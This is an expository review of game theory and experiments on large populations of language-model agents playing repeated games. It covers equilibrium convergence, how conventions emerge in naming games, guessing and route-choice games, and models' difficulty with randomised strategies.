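# Collective behaviour of large populations of language-model agents in repeated games

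## Repeated games, equilibria, conventions and populations of agents

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. If it is given the rules of a game and asked for a move, it will produce one. Researchers therefore build agents, which are players whose choices come from a language model, and have dozens, hundreds or thousands of them play the same game with one another repeatedly. These populations often settle into a pattern that their instructions don't specify, such as everyone using the same word or everyone refusing to cooperate.

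Researchers disagree about what produces collective behaviour in these populations. Some think the agents approach the equilibria that game theory describes. Others think that interaction itself creates conventions, or that training data and prompts determine the outcome before play begins. A more pessimistic view is that self-interest and imitation lead large groups to poor results. Researchers who hold these views all use the vocabulary of repeated games, most of which economists developed decades before language models existed.

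### One round: best responses and equilibria

A stage game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game in every round and can base their actions on earlier rounds. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing an action in each round, given what happened in earlier ones. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others.

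The naming game is a simple case. Two agents each pick a word, without consulting, and want to pick the same one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave each agent 100 points for a match and took away 50 for a mismatch. Suppose there are only two words, Q and M, and the partner picks Q with probability p. Then

- Q earns 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 on average;
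- M earns 100(1 − p) − 50p = 100 − 150p.

Q is the better choice when p is above one half, and M is better when p is below it. If everyone says Q, an agent that switches to M drops from 100 points to −50, so universal Q is an equilibrium. Universal M is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, every agent chooses Q or M with equal probability and earns 25 points on average, but this is unstable because any tilt in the population towards one word makes that word the better choice. The payoffs are the same for Q and M, so something else must decide between them, perhaps luck in the early meetings or a bias in the model.

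In the prisoner's dilemma the difficulty is of another kind. Each player cooperates or defects, with these payoffs (own payoff first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the best response whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, though both players would earn 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. Games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate are called social dilemmas.

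### Many rounds: punishment and the folk theorem

Repetition changes the sums because today's defection can cost something tomorrow. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Now suppose both players follow a harsh rule: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if

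3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5.

So a player who thinks the game is at least as likely to continue as to stop has no reason to defect first. The threat is also believable, since defecting is the best response to a partner who has begun to defect. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the general condition that the one-round gain from deviating must be no larger than δ/(1 − δ) times the loss per round once punishment starts. Here the gain (5 − 3) and the loss (3 − 1) are both 2, so δ must again be at least one half.

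The threat of punishment no longer sustains cooperation when both players know which round is last. No punishment can follow that round, so both defect in it. Since they will defect then regardless, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who reason this way defect in every round of a game announced to last ten rounds, but people mostly don't reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes informal experiments that Howard Raiffa ran around 1950, in which subjects departed from this reasoning whether or not they had been tutored.

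When a repeated dilemma has no known end, learning that a population has reached an equilibrium tells us little about how it plays, because so many outcomes can be equilibria. By the folk theorem, if players are patient enough and see everything that everyone does, then (given a mild technical condition) any feasible set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others can hold it to. In the table above, that minimum is 1. Steady cooperation, which gives each player 3, qualifies, and so do lopsided arrangements in which one player does much better than the other. Constant defection is an equilibrium at any level of patience.

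### Punishment among strangers

The calculation for permanent punishment does not include the number of players. Wolitzky notes that if every agent sees every action, the patience required for cooperation need not rise with population size, N, the number of agents in the whole simulation. The difference in large populations is which agents see which actions.

Suppose a thousand agents are paired at random each round, cannot recognise one another, and observe only what their current partner does. An agent whose partner defects cannot single that partner out for retaliation. It can only defect against whoever it meets next. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that this can be enough to sustain cooperation. Under a contagion strategy, each agent cooperates until it first sees a defection, then defects against everyone. The first defector's partner starts defecting,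 the two of them cause two more agents to defect, and the number of defectors roughly doubles each round until they begin meeting one another. Defection eventually reaches the agent that started it, and the prospect of this deters it from defecting in the first place.

This works less well as N grows, but the effect is gradual. Ten doublings turn one defector into more than a thousand and twenty turn it into more than a million, so the time defection takes to spread grows with the logarithm of the population. Wolitzky's condition is that (1 − δ) log N is close to zero. Still, for any fixed δ below 1, a defector in a large enough population collects its gains long before the consequences arrive.

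Another weakness of the simplest contagion strategy is that a patient agent that sees one early defection may prefer to keep cooperating to slow its spread. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) addresses this by making the punishment milder, for instance by letting a public random signal occasionally restart cooperation. The resulting equilibrium does not require agents to be extremely patient and survives a little noise.

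Cooperation in a large anonymous population does not survive a few agents who defect no matter what. Wolitzky reports a theorem, proved with Takuo Sugaya, that if each agent has some small, independent chance of being a permanent defector, every equilibrium in a large enough anonymous population gives payoffs close to those of mutual defection, however patient the other agents are. An ordinary agent who always defects looks to the others like one more permanent defector, and in a large population one more makes almost no difference to how they play, so the agent loses almost nothing by defecting. Letting agents recognise their partners helps only if the same pairs meet often. Letting them gossip helps much more, because each conversation can carry news about everyone. Language-model agents can share such news if the experimenter allows them to talk.

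Population size, N, is also distinct from group size, n, the number of agents who play one game together. If a thousand agents play in random pairs, N = 1,000 and n = 2. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, held the population at 12 and varied the group size. With δ = 0.9, and payoffs scaled so that full cooperation always pays 1, contagion deters defection as long as the one-round gain from defecting is at most about 0.70 in pairs, 0.85 in groups of six, and 0.90 when all twelve play together. Bigger groups help because more players witness a defection at once, though with less patient players the threshold can rise and fall as groups grow. In their laboratory experiment, people cooperated significantly more in groups of six than in pairs. Cooperation may therefore fall as N grows but not as n grows, even in the same game, so a claim about scale needs to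 specify which of the two it concerns.

### What makes a pattern a convention

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of what makes driving on the right, but not breathing, a convention. As set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a regularity in how a population handles a recurring situation is a convention if (1) everyone conforms to it; (2) everyone expects everyone else to conform; (3) everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions; (4) if nearly everyone conforms, everyone prefers that the rest do too; and (5) everyone would have the same preference about some rival regularity if nearly everyone conformed to that one instead. These conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

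The fourth of the five clauses makes conventions stable, and the fifth makes them arbitrary. Lewis conventions are a proper subset of Nash equilibria.

The economist H. Peyton Young kept most of this account but dropped some of the philosophy. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) defines a convention as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing", or formally, an equilibrium that everyone expects in a game that has several. His earlier paper, *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), models how a population reaches one. Players know only a sample of what others did in the past, choose the best reply to it, and occasionally make mistakes. They need neither common knowledge nor much foresight. If mistakes are rare enough, the population typically spends almost all of the long run at one particular equilibrium, which need not be the best one available. Young showed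 how to compute this equilibrium, but in the two-word naming game his method gives a tie because the words Q and M are interchangeable.

*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes the visible pattern that such processes produce. Nearly everyone conforms to one norm for a long time, then the population suddenly shifts to another once enough people have switched. Communities with little contact can end up with different norms by chance alone.

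Language-model agents fit Lewis's definition badly. In the experiments of Ashery and colleagues, the prompt never mentioned a population, so the agents could not have common knowledge of what it does. Critics found the common-knowledge condition too demanding for people as well. Tyler Burge's counterexample, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language, yet their usage is surely conventional. Robert Sugden, among others, denies that conventions must solve coordination problems, and counts reciprocal cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma as a convention. A looser definition suits artificial populations better. It defines a convention as a shared way of playing that could have been different and that agents follow because others do, and it leaves open whether following the convention is in each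 agent's interest.

### Four ways a population can end up

With that definition, four outcomes come apart that writers on the subject often run together.

A population can be in equilibrium without having a convention. In the equilibrium of a single-round prisoner's dilemma, everyone defects, but this is not a convention because each agent would defect whatever the others did and the game has no other equilibrium.

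It can hold a convention that is also an equilibrium, as when everyone says Q.

A population can also hold a non-equilibrium convention, a stable shared pattern from which at least one agent could gain by deviating alone. For example, a thousand agents might be paired at random in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with each copying whatever most agents did in the previous round. If they all start with the same move, they will repeat it forever, whether it is cooperation or defection, so the pattern is a convention. But if they are cooperating, a single agent that began to defect would earn 5 a round instead of 3 without changing what the majority does. The philosopher Brian Skyrms uses the related term "quasi-convention" for arrangements that everyone would agree to in advance but that some would want to leave once they learned their roles.

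Play may also never settle. If two agents in a naming game start with Q and M, and each adopts the other's word after every mismatch, they will swap words indefinitely. Even a population that has not changed for a hundred rounds may still switch conventions, given the long quiet stretches Young describes.

An equilibrium and a non-equilibrium convention can produce the same record of play. A thousand imitators who all cooperate produce the same data as a thousand agents who all cooperate because the others would punish any defection, but only the second group, if patient enough, is in equilibrium. The groups differ in what would happen if an agent deviated. Game theorists measure this difference by the deviation gain, which is the most that one agent could add to its payoff by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. It is zero for every agent in an equilibrium and positive for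 at least one agent in a non-equilibrium convention.

### A language model as a player

In each round, the experimenter writes the payoffs out as sentences ("if you choose J and the other player chooses F, you win…"), adds a record of earlier rounds, and asks the model for a choice. A script extracts the choice from the model's reply and adds the result to the record for the next round. The model does not change between rounds, so everything an agent has learned about its partners is in the prompt. The payoffs also exist only in the prompt, since the agent earns no money, only points that the experimenter tells it to care about.

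In the naming game of Ashery and colleagues, the prompt contained the rules, an instruction to maximise the agent's own points given the co-player's behaviour, and a memory of the last five interactions. The memory listed both players' words, whether they matched, and the score. The words to choose from appeared in a new random order each time, so that position in the list could not favour one of them. The agents ran at a temperature above zero, so the model picked at random among likely answers and could respond differently to the same prompt. The standard population was 24 copies of one model: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

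In the theory of repeated games, permanent punishment requires an agent to remember the offence permanently. An agent that sees only its last five interactions loses sight of the offence after five more, though its own retaliation may still be visible and lead it to keep punishing. Such a prompt also doesn't specify a discount factor, which measures patience, so experiments are needed to find out whether the model acts as if it had one. For very large populations, researchers sometimes replace live model calls with something extracted from the model, such as a table of its choice probabilities or a rule of play it has written as code.

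The other design decision is who meets whom. Random pairing is the most common choice and the closest to the theory of strangers above. Agents can also play in small groups, drawn afresh each round or kept together, or meet only their neighbours on a network, which can change the result completely. Young describes a naming game that Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli ran with 24 to 96 human subjects at a time. On a ring, where each person could meet only the four nearest, a typical run had produced five local names by round 10, with no settled boundaries between them. When anyone could meet anyone, players failed to coordinate more often at first, but one name was dominant by round 10 and had replaced all the others by round 24.

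The final assumption is that every agent can see what every other agent did. In practice, an agent often sees only a summary, such as the share that cooperated. If actions are slightly noisy and the summary stays the same size as the population grows, one agent's influence on the summary shrinks towards zero. Wolitzky shows that, unless patience rises with population size, players in any equilibrium then act almost as if there were no future rounds.

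### Pairs of models

Researchers studied pairs of models before they studied populations. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play 1,224 two-player games of ten rounds each, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. These models date from 2022 and 2023 and are several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026, so the results are better read as a demonstration of method than as a description of how current models behave.

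In their prisoner's dilemma (8 points each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, and 10 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0), GPT-4 began by cooperating. Against an agent that defected once and cooperated from then on, it never cooperated again. They correctly point out that constant defection is the equilibrium policy when the end is known, but GPT-4 does not seem to have reached it by backward induction. Its play did not change in the last round, nor when the experimenters varied the chance of continuing. When it played a copy of itself, the two cooperated for all ten rounds and took 80 points each, although either could have had 82 by defecting in the last round. Telling GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes was enough to make it forgive a defection.

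GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to match but prefer different options. Each player gets 10 points for matching on their preferred option and 7 for matching on the other. People often solve this by taking turns. Against a partner that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, so it matched half the time and scored 50 points. Following the partner would have scored 85. When the experimenters asked it to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, but it began to alternate itself only when the prompt made it predict before choosing.

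Small changes in wording thus led GPT-4 to forgive rather than hold a grudge and to take turns rather than remain stubborn, but relabelling the options or calling the points dollars mostly did not. Akata and colleagues studied only two-player games, and suggested using games with more players, such as public goods games, to find out how "societies" of models behave.

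## The case that populations approach equilibrium

An agent that has seen enough of how others play should be able to predict them. If it responds well to its predictions, and everyone else does the same, the population should end up near a Nash equilibrium. The agents don't need to know any game theory, talk to one another or have practised the game. Language models may be suited to making these predictions because developers train them to predict how a text continues, and a record of play is a text.

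In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer worked out a version of this argument for idealised players, who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always play a best response to those beliefs. They proved that such players eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as their initial beliefs did not rule out what the others in fact do. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends the result to players that behave more like language models.

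### Sampling instead of maximising

Language models are poor maximisers. They draw their answers at random from a probability distribution, and Kang points to experiments in which their choices did not fit the probabilities they had stated. The proof therefore drops the assumption that agents maximise expected utility, meaning payoff averaged over everything an agent thinks might happen. Instead, an agent does the following:

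1. It keeps a list of strategies that the others might be following, with a probability for each.
2. After each round it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that strategies that predicted the latest moves gain weight. The updated distribution is called the posterior.
3. It draws one strategy from the list at random, in proportion to the posterior.
4. It plays a best response to that strategy, as if it were certain of it.

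Acting on a single guess costs something. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the loss, judged by the agent's own beliefs, is at most

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where the p's are the posterior probabilities. D is the chance that two separate draws would give different strategies. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its partner always cooperates and that its partner tosses a coin each round. D is then 0.5. Five cooperative moves in a row are 32 times as likely from the steady cooperator, so the probabilities become 32/33 and 1/33, and D falls to about 0.06. After ten such moves it is about 0.002. The agent still picks at random, but it almost always picks the same thing.

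The argument assumes a lot about the agents. Each must see every action, and its beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives nonzero probability to anything the others' strategies can produce. For the sampling method, the list of strategies must be finite and include the one the others actually follow. Play must also eventually rule out every other strategy on the list, except those against which every plan would earn the same.

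That last condition is stricter than it looks. A partner who always cooperates and a partner who would punish any defection make identical moves as long as nobody defects, so an agent that never defects can't tell them apart, though it ought to treat them differently. Kang avoids this problem by choosing lists on which every wrong strategy eventually predicts a move that doesn't happen, and by leaving off near-duplicates of the right strategy.

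The theorem covers any finite number of players, but the list of possible combinations of opponents' strategies can grow very fast as players are added. If each opponent might follow any of five strategies, an agent with one opponent needs five entries. An agent with 23 opponents, as in the standard naming-game population of Ashery and colleagues, would need 5²³, or about 12 quadrillion. The agents in that experiment also saw only their own last five meetings.

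### What "weakly close" means

Under these assumptions, Kang proves that play becomes "weakly close" to a Nash equilibrium. This means that for any tolerance ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round T after which play always stays within ε of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could add more than ε to its payoff by deviating alone.

The distance here compares the probabilities of what will happen over the next round, the next two rounds and so on, giving each comparison half the weight of the one before. Two patterns of play that agree for ten rounds and then have nothing in common are at most 1/1024 apart. Play that is close to equilibrium by this measure therefore has to match it in the near future but can differ greatly from it later.

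The distance also compares only the moves agents make, not how they would respond to a deviation. Suppose two agents cooperate because each wrongly believes that the other would punish a defection. Their moves are exactly those of a cooperative equilibrium, so their distance from it is zero, yet either could gain by defecting. The general theorem allows for this because beliefs have to become accurate only about moves that players actually make. The sampling method avoids the problem only by assuming that play reveals the true strategy.

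The theorem does not identify which equilibrium the agents approach, and by the folk theorem there may be a great many. It also gives no speed of convergence. T is finite, but it depends on how play unfolds and has no stated upper limit, so it could be ten rounds or ten million.

### Looking one round ahead

Akata and colleagues got GPT-4 to take turns by making it predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Kang proves that when all agents reason this way, predicting the next move and then best-responding to it, they reach an equilibrium, but only an equilibrium of the stage game.

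In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to either move, so an agent that looks only one round ahead defects however accurately it predicts the other player's move. The benefit of cooperating comes in later rounds, so an agent has to compare whole plans, such as cooperating throughout or defecting now and being punished afterwards.

Kang also extends the theorem to agents that do not know the payoffs. Each agent sees only its own payoff after each round, with random noise added, and keeps a second list, which contains possible payoff tables. It draws a strategy from the first list and a payoff table from the second, then best-responds to the pair. The conclusion still holds if the true table is on the list, the agent knows what kind of noise to expect, and experience eventually rules out the tables that would lead it to a worse plan.

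### Two players, five games

Kang's experiments had two players in each game, both copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from 2026, so they did not test a population. Each pair played at least 200 rounds, and from then on each round had a 0.75 probability of being followed by another. Kang ran each combination of game and method 20 times. Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the other three, firms chose when to run price promotions, a helper supported a recipient who could work or shirk, and a seller picked the quality of a good that a buyer could refuse.

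The model played each game in three ways: by answering directly with its reasoning switched off, by predicting the partner's next move first, and by posterior sampling. Scoring covered rounds 190 to 200. One measure was whether the pair was playing any equilibrium. All three methods scored 100% on it in all five games, except that direct answers scored 0% in the seller's game. The measure is lenient, since in the prisoner's dilemma it accepts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so a pair fails only when the two players make different moves.

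In a harder test, the prompt described a specific cooperative pattern and told each agent to expect its partner to follow it. Agents using posterior sampling followed the pattern in 99.5 to 100% of the scored rounds, and agents using the other two methods followed it in 0% in every game. When the agents also had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations, the rate with posterior sampling ranged from 72.7% (prisoner's dilemma) to 79.1% (helper and recipient), and the other two stayed at or below 15%.

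The large gap is partly due to a program that did the planning. In the posterior-sampling runs, the model picked its partner's likely strategy from a fixed menu. The program then simulated a set of candidate replies against that strategy and chose the one with the highest value. The experiment is good evidence that Qwen 3.5-27B can recognise a strategy described in the prompt, and that a search program can do the planning. It is weaker evidence that models would plan ahead with ordinary prompting, since without the program they mostly settled on one-round equilibria.

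### Guessing two thirds of the average

The largest early test used a game that needs no planning. In *Very Large-Scale Multi-Agent Simulation in AgentScope*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024) had agents report a number from 0 to 100, and the agent closest to two thirds of the average won. AgentScope is a platform from Alibaba for running many agents at once.

If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, and the best report is two-thirds of that, 33.3. If everyone works that out, the average will be 33.3 and the best report is 22.2. The next steps give 14.8 and 9.9, and after k steps the number is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which falls below 1 at the tenth step. Only 0 is an equilibrium. If everyone reported the same number x above 0, the target would be 2x/3, and an agent could win alone by reporting a slightly lower number.

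Answers from Qwen2-72B, one of six models in the study, followed these steps almost word for word. One answer went from 50 to 33.33, 22.22 and 14.81, added that real players would not all reason that far, and ended with a report of 14.

Pan and colleagues then had agents play repeatedly and announced the winning number, which was two thirds of the average, after each round. These were the average reports of the Qwen2-72B agents:

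| Prompt | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 35.30 | 25.16 |
| Rules, and "think step by step" | 6.11 | 2.02 |
| As above, and all players are rational | 1.55 | 0.14 |
| As above, and all players will try to guess the others' strategies | 1.69 | 0.15 |

If every agent repeated the last winning number, the average would fall by a third each round, leaving 44% of it after two rounds. If every agent chose two thirds of the last winning number, 20% would be left. Among agents prompted to reason, the average in round 5 was 33% of its round 3 value, which is between these two figures, and the study includes answers of both kinds. Among agents given only the rules of the game, it was 71%, so their average was moving towards 0, but more slowly than if they had copied the last winning number.

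The number of agents behind these averages is unclear, because Pan and colleagues describe the population only as "a large number of agents". The platform's runs with a million agents measured computing speed. When the study does give a count for repeated play, it is 1,500 agents, with 500 each on Llama3-70B, MistralAI-8×22B and Qwen2-72B. Almost all reported numbers near 0 in the last round. The Mistral agents had reported 0, the equilibrium strategy, from the start. They did worse in the first round than the Qwen agents, most of whose reports were between 0 and 50, because the equilibrium strategy does poorly while the other agents are still far from it.

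This game is famous, so the models may have remembered the answer. To check, Pan and colleagues changed the fraction. The winning number was 6.21 with a fraction of one half and 11.85 with 51/100, though the two games are practically the same. With 51/100, it dropped to 6.46 when the prompt mentioned that this was a variation of the well-known game. Some of the apparent reasoning was therefore recall. But in a version with its equilibrium at 10, some agents worked out the answer in the first round and others moved towards it over time, so it was not all recall.

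Newer tests cover more models and settings, but not more agents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the guessing game. The models' scores for depth of strategic reasoning were fairly close together, between 0.54 and 0.90, but their willingness to cooperate varied far more. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues in which models guessed about 18 and people about 37, so models tend to start nearer the equilibrium than people.

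Teo's own experiments count against the idea that models then learn from play. They used Qwen 2.5, an older family, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models played a single round of the guessing game and, in groups of four, ten rounds of a public goods game in which each token a player contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member. Contributing nothing is the best response whatever the others do. People start by giving about half of their tokens and give less as the rounds pass, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size, with no drop in an announced last round. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game. Better predictions of the other players' contributions would not have helped these agents. The argument for convergence also requires agents to best-respond, and these agents did not.

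### Travellers and travel times

Transport researchers can test agents against the user equilibrium, in which no traveller can shorten a trip by switching routes while everyone else keeps theirs, so all the routes in use between two places take the same time. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 language-model agents chose between two routes on each of 20 simulated days, with a memory of past travel times. On day 1, all 40 took the route that would have been faster with no traffic. The flows then quickly settled at a split that made the two travel times equal.

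An invented example shows what keeps such a split in place. Suppose route 1 takes 10 minutes plus half a minute for each user, and route 2 takes 15 minutes plus half a minute for each user. If all 40 agents use route 1, the trip takes 30 minutes, and one agent switching to route 2 would take only 15.5. If 25 use route 1 and 15 use route 2, both routes take 22.5 minutes, and switching would lengthen any agent's trip to 23.

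*AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* (2024) reports that agents converged towards user equilibrium on a larger network linking two residential areas to two shopping centres. The prompt told the agents they were selfish. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), most models in that line of work ended with average travel times within 10% of equilibrium, and GPT-4o came within 1.33%. *Toward LLM-Agent-Based Modeling of Transportation Systems* (2024) reports that agents choosing departure times at a bottleneck came close to equilibrium after a short period of exploration.

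*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* also replaced the language model with a simple formula, fitted to route choices made by a DeepSeek model. In the formula, the chance of switching routes rises with the time a switch would save. Sixteen simulated travellers on two routes ended 4.7% from equilibrium and, at least for the formula, the gap shrank as the number of travellers grew.

In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, however, Sun and Li (2025) found that agents that left the whole decision to the language model remained unstable on three road networks and did not reliably approach user equilibrium. This result conflicts less with the more favourable findings than it seems to, because average travel times can be close to equilibrium while individuals keep changing routes. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* also mentions this persistent switching.

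If all the agents react to the previous day's travel times in the same way, they can overshoot. In the example above, all 40 would leave route 1 for route 2, find that it now takes 35 minutes, and go back. Traffic settles only if some agents stay on their route. The 40-agent study made its agents reluctant to change routes. Sun and Li used one model to represent each group of similar travellers and identify which routes had gone well. A fixed formula then shifted the group's traffic towards those routes in steps that shrank over time. This system came close to user equilibrium and stayed there. Part of the convergence in route-choice studies therefore comes from resistance to switching that the researchers built in.

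### Why these games are easy

Guessing games and two-route choices share several features that favour convergence. The best response depends on a single number, an average or a travel time, so an agent doesn't have to understand the other agents individually. Agents who respond to that number, if not too abruptly, move the population closer to equilibrium, since lower guesses pull down the average and each driver who leaves a slow road makes it faster. Each game also has only one equilibrium, 0 in the guessing game and a particular split of traffic in the route choice, whereas agents in the naming game have to settle on one of several equally good words. Agents only need to look one round ahead, because neither equilibrium depends on the threat of later punishment.

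Finally, neither game requires any agent to randomise. When an equilibrium does require it, the case for convergence is much weaker.

### Equilibria that need randomising

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who notices a pattern in a player's choices can beat that player. In the only equilibrium, both players use a mixed strategy, choosing each option with probability one third. Kang's theorem does not cover this game because it excludes games in which every player would do worse by committing to one action and letting the opponent reply than it could guarantee itself by randomising.

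Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models on a similar game, a lopsided form of matching pennies. Row wants to match Column, Column wants to avoid a match, and k is 2, 4 or 8 (Row's payoff first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns 2 − p from Left and 1 + p from Right. These are equal when p is one half, so Row should play Top half the time whatever the value of k. By the same reasoning, Column should play Left with probability 1/k. Each player's mix should therefore depend on the other's payoffs, which is counterintuitive, and the models based their choices on their own payoffs instead. When k was 8, all six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose Top as Row in at least 95% of their replies. An opponent who knew this could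 play Right and win nearly every time. People make the same mistake, with 96% choosing Top in the human experiment that Foster adapted.

When k was 2, the models chose Top about half the time, as the equilibrium requires, but only because half of the prompts listed it first. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. This casts doubt on Affonso's finding that models come close to the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies. That study shuffled the order of the options every round, so a model that always chose the first one would have appeared to choose at random.

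Working out the right mix of actions and playing it are separate skills. When Foster told the models what probabilities to use, none reproduced them reliably, even when shown their earlier choices. A tool that supplied random numbers fixed this, but most models could still be exploited in the game because they chose the wrong mix. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the correct strategy but did not follow it. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that stronger models randomised more when the prompt said that uniform random play was the equilibrium, though not consistently. A more effective prompt, from *String Seed of Thought* (2025), has the model write an arbitrary string and derive its choice from it. This was enough for a model to defend itself against strong rock-paper-scissors programs in matches of 100 games.

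A large population can sometimes be close to equilibrium even if no agent randomises. If 900 agents meet strangers at random, and 300 always play rock, 300 paper and 300 scissors, no agent can predict its next opponent's move, and the population is very close to equilibrium. Much the same can happen when drivers divide themselves between two roads. But this works only if the agents differ, and copies of one model tend to favour the same choice, as the 40 travellers did on their first day. Foster warns that an opponent who learns one copy's habits could exploit all the others.

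## The case that populations form conventions through interaction

When a game has several equilibria, we can't tell from the argument for convergence which one a population will reach. Ashery and colleagues think interactions between agents determine this. In their view, agents who only try to match whoever they meet can end up with one convention for the whole population, even though they aren't rewarded for agreement across the population. They also think we can't find out which convention will win by testing agents one at a time. "What they do together can't be reduced to what they do alone," Ashery said in the university's announcement, by Quadir.

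*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) describes the underlying hypothesis as "global coordination results from purely local incentives". The paper responds to critics who suspect that the models had read about experiments on how conventions form. Researchers had tested the hypothesis on much simpler agents, and then on people, before testing it on language models.

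### Simple agents and paid volunteers

The simplest version is the minimal naming game, described in *A Gentle Introduction to the Minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2016). N agents need a name for one object, and each starts with an empty list of words. At every step, a speaker and a hearer are chosen at random.

1. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
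2. If the hearer has that word too, both agents delete all their other words.
3. If the hearer doesn't have it, the hearer adds it to its list.

Suppose the speaker knows "dax" and "wug" and the hearer knows only "wug". If the speaker says "wug", both keep only that word. If the speaker says "dax", the hearer then knows both words.

Early on, the agents invent about N/2 different words, and most meetings fail. The words then spread, and the agents' lists grow until they overlap. Meetings begin to succeed more often, each success deletes rival words, and the population moves quite abruptly to a single word. The number of meetings this takes grows roughly as N^1.5, so a population twice the size needs about 2.8 times as many meetings, or 1.4 times as many per agent. These agents don't prefer any word to another, so the winning word is random.

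*The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) reports the human experiment that Young describes. Volunteers saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning $0.50 if it matched their partner's choice and losing $0.25 if it didn't. In groups of 24 where anyone could be paired with anyone, the leading name's share passed 60% by round 12, and the groups reached full agreement between rounds 20 and 22. A group of 96 took about as long. The participants from these groups who were questioned afterwards all knew the winning name, but none knew how many people were using it.

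A celebrity's name might have helped some groups agree sooner. To rule this out, Centola and Baronchelli repeated the experiment with a fixed list of ten names, shown to each person in a different order, and got the same result.

### From mismatches to consensus

Ashery and colleagues replaced the volunteers with language models and kept the two-to-one ratio of reward to penalty. They paired agents at random and usually gave them ten letters to choose from and a memory of five meetings.

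According to Ashery and colleagues, the prompt instead described a "partnership game" of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2, and listed the choices of up to five different partners as though Player 2 had made them all. An agent therefore had good reason to think it had only one partner. The prompt also asked for the word first and the reason afterwards, so that written reasoning could not influence the choice. Some agents knowingly chose a losing word to hurt the other player, even though both players always get the same payoff.

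At the start of a run, agents have empty memories and ten letters to choose from. Two unbiased agents match only one time in ten, so most pairs lose 50 points. Several letters are about equally common for a while. Then one gets ahead, agents encounter it more often, and it takes up more of the five places in each memory. The other letters disappear, and all 24 agents choose the same letter at every meeting.

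Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached this point by population round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. (In a population round, each agent plays at least once on average.) The success rate rose in much the same way as in the minimal naming game with ten words. Llama 3 populations of 200 agents also reached consensus, in about as many population rounds. Llama 3 populations also did so with pools ranging from 2 words to all 26 letters.

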